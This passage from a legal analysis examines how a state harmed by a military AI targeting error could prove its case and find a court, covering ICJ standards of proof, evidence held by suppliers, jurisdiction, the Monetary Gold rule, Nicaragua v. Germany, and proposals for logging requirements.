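Under the 2011 Articles, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act. A member is responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on it, or if it used the organisation to evade one of its own obligations. If NATO alone were responsible for a $10 million loss, the victim's state could not claim $312,500 from each of the 32 members. The members should take appropriate measures to enable NATO to pay, but they would owe that duty within the alliance, and the victim's state could not easily enforce it.

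## Proving the case and finding a court

Every way of dividing State E's $10 million assumes that a court has heard the case and established what happened. There is a good argument that the existing rules are mostly adequate, and that claims over military AI will usually fail because the victim's state cannot get the evidence or has no court to go to. In the best example, the unchecked approval, State A clearly broke its duty to verify the target, but E has to show that the officers did not check, and A holds the only record of what they did.

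### The burden and standard of proof

At the International Court of Justice, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States said that Iran had fired the missile that hit a tanker off Kuwait in 1987. The judges held that the United States had not proved this, because the evidence was suggestive but insufficient.

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof, and it demands more certainty for graver accusations. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which mostly dealt with less extreme violations of the law of war, required "clear and convincing" evidence. An English civil court requires only that an allegation be more likely true than not.

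These differences matter because evidence about AI is often statistical. In the earlier calculation, about 78% of the model's errors after the secret update would not have occurred without it. If E could prove only this figure and that the clinic was one of the errors, it would have shown that the update was probably a cause. That might satisfy a national court in a civil claim, though many judges dislike deciding cases on percentages alone. The International Court of Justice would almost certainly want evidence about the strike itself.

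The International Court of Justice can infer facts when the opposing state controls the evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, it accepted that Britain could hardly obtain direct proof from inside Albania, and allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". It also sent naval experts to the coast to find out what Albanian lookouts could have seen. But the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A clinic might be bombed because someone approved the strike without checking it, or because of a bad update, old data or a reasonable mistake, so the damage alone would not be enough to infer a breach. Forty similar strikes in a week would make the innocent explanations much less plausible.

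E might get more help from the *Diallo* case of 2010, in which Guinea complained that Congo had expelled a businessman without giving him the procedural rights he was due. The judges thought it unfair to make Guinea prove that Congo had not followed the procedure, because Congo could produce the documents if it had. E's claim that nobody checked the target is also a claim that something was not done. But the Court said that the burden of proof depends on the type of case, and it has never applied this reasoning to a targeting decision.

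A state that withholds evidence from the International Court of Justice risks little. The Court can ask for a document and take formal note of a refusal, but it cannot compel the state to produce it. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court declined to request the uncensored minutes of Serbia's defence council, although Bosnia thought they might prove its case.

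### Evidence from each layer of the system

Satellite images, videos and bomb fragments may show what the building was and whose aircraft hit it, which is usually enough for E to attribute the attack to A. To prove that A broke a rule, E also needs records that several organisations hold in different countries.

| Layer | What E would need | Who probably holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
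| Data | The date of the location record and of its last confirmation | D's intelligence service, and A if D sent the dates | D may forbid A to pass on its intelligence |
| Model | The exact version, its test results and any error reports | The company in B, and A if it runs its own copy | Trade secrets, or deletion of old versions |
| Platform | The prompt, score and threshold, and what the officer saw | A or the company that runs the platform | Military secrecy, or no recording of the screen |
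| Servers | The time of each update and who had access | The cloud company in C | Customer confidentiality and short storage periods |
| Approval | Who approved the target, when, and after looking at what | A | Military secrecy |
| Weapon | The programmed coordinates and the aircraft's video | A | Military secrecy, or overwritten recordings |

The most useful record depends on what went wrong. If an officer approved 200 nominations four seconds apart, the approval times alone would be strong evidence that the officer did not check the nominations. To prove that the data was old, E would mainly need the date on D's record. The secret update would be the hardest to prove, because E would have to compare the old model with the new one.

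Even a saved copy of the model might not reproduce the error. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Investigators would also need the model's settings, any documents the platform had retrieved for it and the surrounding software. Where users can choose among several models, as they can in Maven, the log has to record which one they chose.

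A good recording can show that witnesses were mistaken. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing. The tapes allowed the Navy's investigators to conclude that the equipment had worked and that the crew had misread it under stress. The public learned of this because the Navy chose to publish the findings.

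#### Secrets held by suppliers

A claimant who cannot get records from A might ask a supplier for them. American law lets people involved in a foreign case ask a US court to order someone in the United States to give evidence. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had held at secret prisons, used this law to seek evidence from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation. In 2022 the US Supreme Court let the government block the request as a threat to national security, although the contractors were private citizens and much of what had happened was already public. The government could make the same objection if E asked an American company for a targeting system's logs.

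Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle. National courts regularly order parties to keep commercial evidence confidential, and an expert could test a model on the company's premises without taking a copy. The International Court of Justice has no well-developed procedure for secret evidence, but it can appoint experts. The supplier may also have little evidence to hand over. Anthropic, for instance, says it cannot see how the Pentagon uses a model after deployment.

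### Consent to the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so the families would need E's government to bring their case. Both governments must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. They can do so by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or making a general declaration.

The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I do not give the Court jurisdiction over disputes, so E cannot sue A there merely because both have ratified them. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. Iran's declaration covers only questions of state immunity (Marquardt, 2026, *Necessitated Negotiations*), so Iran has no obvious way to take the Minab strike to the Court.

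Declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction often contain exceptions for military matters. Germany's excludes disputes connected with sending its forces abroad or with the military use of its territory, and Marquardt gives the American base at Ramstein as an example of what the second exception covers. If State C had copied that wording, it could argue that the exception covered a data centre running A's targeting system. Germany also refuses cases from states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing, so a state cannot accept it after a strike and sue Germany immediately.

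The Genocide Convention lets states bring disputes under it to the Court, which gives governments a reason to present their complaints as genocide. This route would not help E if A's officers were merely careless, because genocide requires intent.

Victims can apply to the European Court of Human Rights themselves, but only against a state that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights. In July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for the 2014 downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine. The people who fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but the judges found that nobody had taken steps to verify the target. The ruling suggests that the court can examine a targeting mistake without knowing exactly who made it. Victims cannot use this route against the United States, Israel or Iran, which are not parties to the Convention.

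### The Monetary Gold rule

Suppose A has never accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction but D has. E could try to sue D alone for sending the coordinates. A rule from a 1954 case would make this difficult. That case concerned gold belonging to Albania's central bank that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943.

After the war, Britain wanted the gold because Albania had not paid the compensation it owed for *Corfu Channel*. Italy wanted it because Albania had nationalised the bank, in which Italy had a financial interest. Italy sued Britain, France and the United States, which were responsible for distributing the gold. To decide Italy's claim, the judges would first have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the case. They declined to rule because Albania's legal interests "would form the very subject-matter of the decision"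 (quoted in Völkerrechtsblog).

Just Security's *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2025) explains that under the rule, the Court refuses a case only if the absent state's responsibility is a logical prerequisite for the respondent's. If the absent state's responsibility merely follows from the judgment, the case can go ahead. Nauru could sue Australia without Britain and New Zealand because the judges could assess Australia's conduct first, even if their reasoning would then apply equally to its two partners.

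In 1995 the Court used the rule again to refuse Portugal's claim against Australia over a treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. The judges could not assess Australia's conduct without first asking whether Indonesia was entitled to make the treaty. The University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* calls this a wider version of the rule, because Portugal had asked nothing of Indonesia.

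Applied to the State A example, the rule has an odd effect.

| E's claim when A is absent | Must the judges first find that A broke the law? | Can the claim go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| D knowingly assisted the strike under Article 16 | Yes | Probably not |
| B failed to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions | Lawyers disagree | Perhaps |
| C knowingly let A use its territory for unlawful attacks | Probably | Doubtful |
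| D broke a duty of its own to keep its data accurate | No | Yes, if E can show that D owed such a duty |

After the UN commission's report, E's claim against D under Article 16 was its strongest against any state other than A, but it is also the claim that the Monetary Gold rule blocks most clearly. The claims more likely to survive the rule depend on duties that many governments dispute. The rule does not protect A if E sues it, because the judges can assess A's attack without first judging B, C or D.

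### Nicaragua v. Germany

A pending case may show how far the rule protects states that supply arms. Nicaragua sued Germany on 1 March 2024 over its support for Israel in Gaza. It accuses Germany of assisting genocide, failing to prevent it, and failing to ensure respect for IHL. Its other claims concern Palestinian self-determination and racial discrimination. Israel denies committing genocide and is not a party to the case. SIPRI estimates that Germany provided 31% of Israel's major arms imports from 2021 to 2025, according to *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide by Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that supports the claim.

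#### The April 2024 order

Nicaragua asked for urgent orders while the case continued. It wanted Germany to suspend military aid to Israel that could facilitate serious violations, ensure that Israel did not misuse equipment already delivered, and resume funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. On 30 April 2024 the judges refused by 15 votes to one.

The judges at the International Court of Justice relied heavily on information from Germany. The court's summary of its order, *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), describes the German licensing system and the fall in the value of new licences, from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany also told the judges that 98% of the licences since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment" and not "war weapons". The only dissenter, Awn Al-Khasawneh, pointed out that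 Germany had licensed 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons, although Hamas had no tanks.

The fall in exports did not last. Just Security's *The Fall and Rise of German Arms Exports to Israel* (2025) calculated from German parliamentary figures that Germany licensed at least €234 million more in the 13 months or so after it appeared before the Court. Nicaragua later put the total from April 2024 to June 2026 at more than €1.15 billion. Just Security does not accuse Germany of lying, because Germany never promised to keep exports low. But the episode shows that relying on a supplier state's own account of its exports is risky, and that a parliament can bring out evidence the Court did not have.

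The order also let Nicaragua's case continue, because the Court did not manifestly lack jurisdiction. It reminded all states of their obligations on arms transfers. In a separate declaration, Judge Sarah Cleveland wrote that a state must actively find out whether there is a risk that the recipient will use the weapons unlawfully. If the full Court agreed, a supplier state could not defend itself by saying that it had never asked how its customer used a targeting model.

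#### Germany's objections

Germany had three months after receiving Nicaragua's full written case to object to the Court hearing it. It objected on the last permitted day, 21 October 2025, which automatically suspended the main proceedings (Talmon 2025, *Nicaragua v. Germany*). That month Germany also changed its declaration to require six months' written notice of any future claim. Marquardt sees the change as a response to Nicaragua's case, although it does not affect that case.

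The Court heard the objections from 7 to 10 September 2026. Germany argued that there was no legal dispute when Nicaragua sued, because Germany had not had a chance to answer the accusations. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed to press releases and to documents they had sent to the German foreign ministry, according to *Nicaragua Tells ICJ* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle. Germany also said that many of the claims concerned situations from before its 2008 declaration, and that Nicaragua had not met the conditions for suing under the treaty on racial discrimination.

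The Monetary Gold objection matters most for suppliers. In a 2024 pleading published by the German Federal Foreign Office, Germany told the judges that alleged Israeli violations were "the essential bedrock" of the case. In 2026 its agent, Julia Monar, warned that allowing the Court to rule indirectly on the conduct of absent states would set a "dangerous" precedent, according to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026).

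Alain Pellet replied for Nicaragua that it wanted a ruling only on Germany's own duties, and that a serious risk of violations was enough to trigger them, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Germany's lawyers had pointed out the day before that in *Bosnia v. Serbia* the Court had said a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Pellet acknowledged the passage but read it narrowly. He added that the judges could in any case treat Israel's violations of international law as established, because the Court had already found some in its advisory opinions.

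Just Security defends the case differently, arguing that the judges need only find that Israeli officials committed genocide or war crimes and that Germany failed to use its influence over them, without attributing the crimes to Israel. The logic is sound, but a court may find the distinction artificial, because an official's conduct in war is almost automatically the state's. The argument would also help E less than it would help Nicaragua, since A's officers may have made a careless mistake without committing any crime. Even Just Security accepts that a claim under the ordinary rule on aid or assistance would at least have to wait for a ruling on Israel in South Africa's separate case.

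In *Empty Promises*, Goldmann (2026) considers most of Germany's objections unconvincing, "with the possible exception of the Monetary Gold argument". The Court was still considering the objections in October 2026. In *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, van den Berg (2026) expected a ruling by the end of the year, while Talmon had predicted one in the first half of 2027. If the case survives, Talmon does not expect a final judgment before 2030, and a supplier could release dozens of new versions of a targeting model by then.

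### Sudan v. United Arab Emirates

Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates, brought in March 2025, lasted two months. Sudan accused the Emirates of complicity in genocide by arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has attacked the Masalit people in Darfur. The Emirates denied arming the group.

Sudan and the United Arab Emirates are both parties to the Genocide Convention, but when the Emirates joined in 2005 it entered a reservation rejecting the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice. On 5 May 2025 the Court held that it manifestly lacked jurisdiction and removed Sudan's case by nine votes to seven, without examining the evidence about the weapons. The United States and China have similar reservations, so such a claim against either of them would have got no further, however well it was argued or proved.

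### National courts and state immunity

The families could sue A in E's courts, but A would claim immunity. Customary law generally prevents one state's courts from judging another state's military acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany, even though German forces had committed many of the crimes in Italy and nobody disputed how serious they were. Italy's constitutional court refused to accept the ruling in 2014, and a few other national courts have also rejected immunity for grave crimes. A judgment from such a court would still be hard to collect, because a state's property abroad has its own immunity.

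A has no foreign-state immunity in its own courts, but judges there may refuse to review military decisions. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the United States had linked to chemical weapons and al-Qaeda. The owner sued, saying this was a mistake. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to attack. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected claims by relatives of Afghans killed in a 2009 air strike that a German officer had ordered near Kunduz. It held that the German law on compensation for officials' wrongs did not cover military operations abroad.

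Suing a supplier instead of the state may also fail. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued both the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed all the claims in 1992, reasoning that neither the military nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people American forces fired on in combat. Iran had also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

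Courts have also limited lawsuits against supplier and host states. In the F-35 and Ramstein cases, British, Dutch and German judges left much of the assessment to their governments.

### The Hawija bombing

The lawsuit over a Dutch air strike in Iraq shows what victims can achieve in the attacker's own courts. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where the Islamic State group made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands, part of an American-led coalition, did not publicly admit that its aircraft were responsible until 2019, after Dutch journalists had identified them.

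Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state in The Hague. State immunity did not apply, and the Netherlands could not use its American partner's involvement to block the case under the Monetary Gold rule, which limits only international courts. Attribution was also simple, because Dutch pilots had dropped the bombs. The dispute is about whether the Dutch should have foreseen the second explosion and whether they were entitled to rely on American intelligence and damage estimates. State A would face a similar question about D in the version of the example with the old data.

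The claimants still had no final judgment ten years after the strike. An official commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too much on its partners' information. The defence ministry had believed that the cockpit video no longer existed, but in March 2025 it announced that the recording had been found at an air base. A ministry that can lose track of a video for a decade could easily lose an outdated version of a targeting model.

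Another case in the same court suggests how judges can deal with a lack of evidence. In November 2022 The Hague District Court held that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed a walled farm compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007. The judges found that the state had not given enough information to support its claim that the compound was a military target. This was only a first-instance ruling under Dutch law. But if other courts took the same approach, A could no longer benefit from keeping its approval records secret.

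### The cost of better evidence

A duty to keep logs would help E most. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to record events automatically, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Storage would cost A almost nothing. If each nomination left 50 megabytes of images, prompts and scores, 1,000 nominations a day would produce about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Officers' time would cost more, because spending 15 seconds typing a reason for each decision would take them more than four hours a day in total.

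The main risk is to security, because an enemy who saw the log would learn what A's sensors can detect and how A chooses its targets. A could keep the log secret and send a neutral body only a cryptographic hash of it each day, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. A could then not rewrite the log undetected after a bad strike. The hash would not prove that the officers had told the truth when they filled in the log, or force A to show it to anyone.

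B could also make it a condition of the export licence that suppliers keep every version of a model, along with its test results and error reports. This would create a copy of the evidence outside A's control. However, A might then prefer a supplier from a country with no such rule, and suppliers would have to protect files that both A's enemies and the victims' lawyers wanted. Where a supplier cannot see how A uses the model, only A or its cloud provider can preserve the prompts and approvals.

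An independent inquiry could examine secret records and publish only its conclusions. Additional Protocol I provides for a standing body to do this, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but it needs the consent of the states concerned. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an inquiry after the American attack on its hospital in Kunduz in 2015, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan agreed. The commission has existed since 1991 and carried out its first investigation in 2017, into an explosion that killed a paramedic with an international monitoring mission in eastern Ukraine.

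Governments could agree to inquiries in advance, for example in their contracts for shared targeting systems. A would have to let outsiders with security clearance see its records, and could face a damaging report in the middle of a war. Even with these measures, E could get a legal ruling only if A had accepted a court's jurisdiction before the strike or agreed to a claims commission afterwards.
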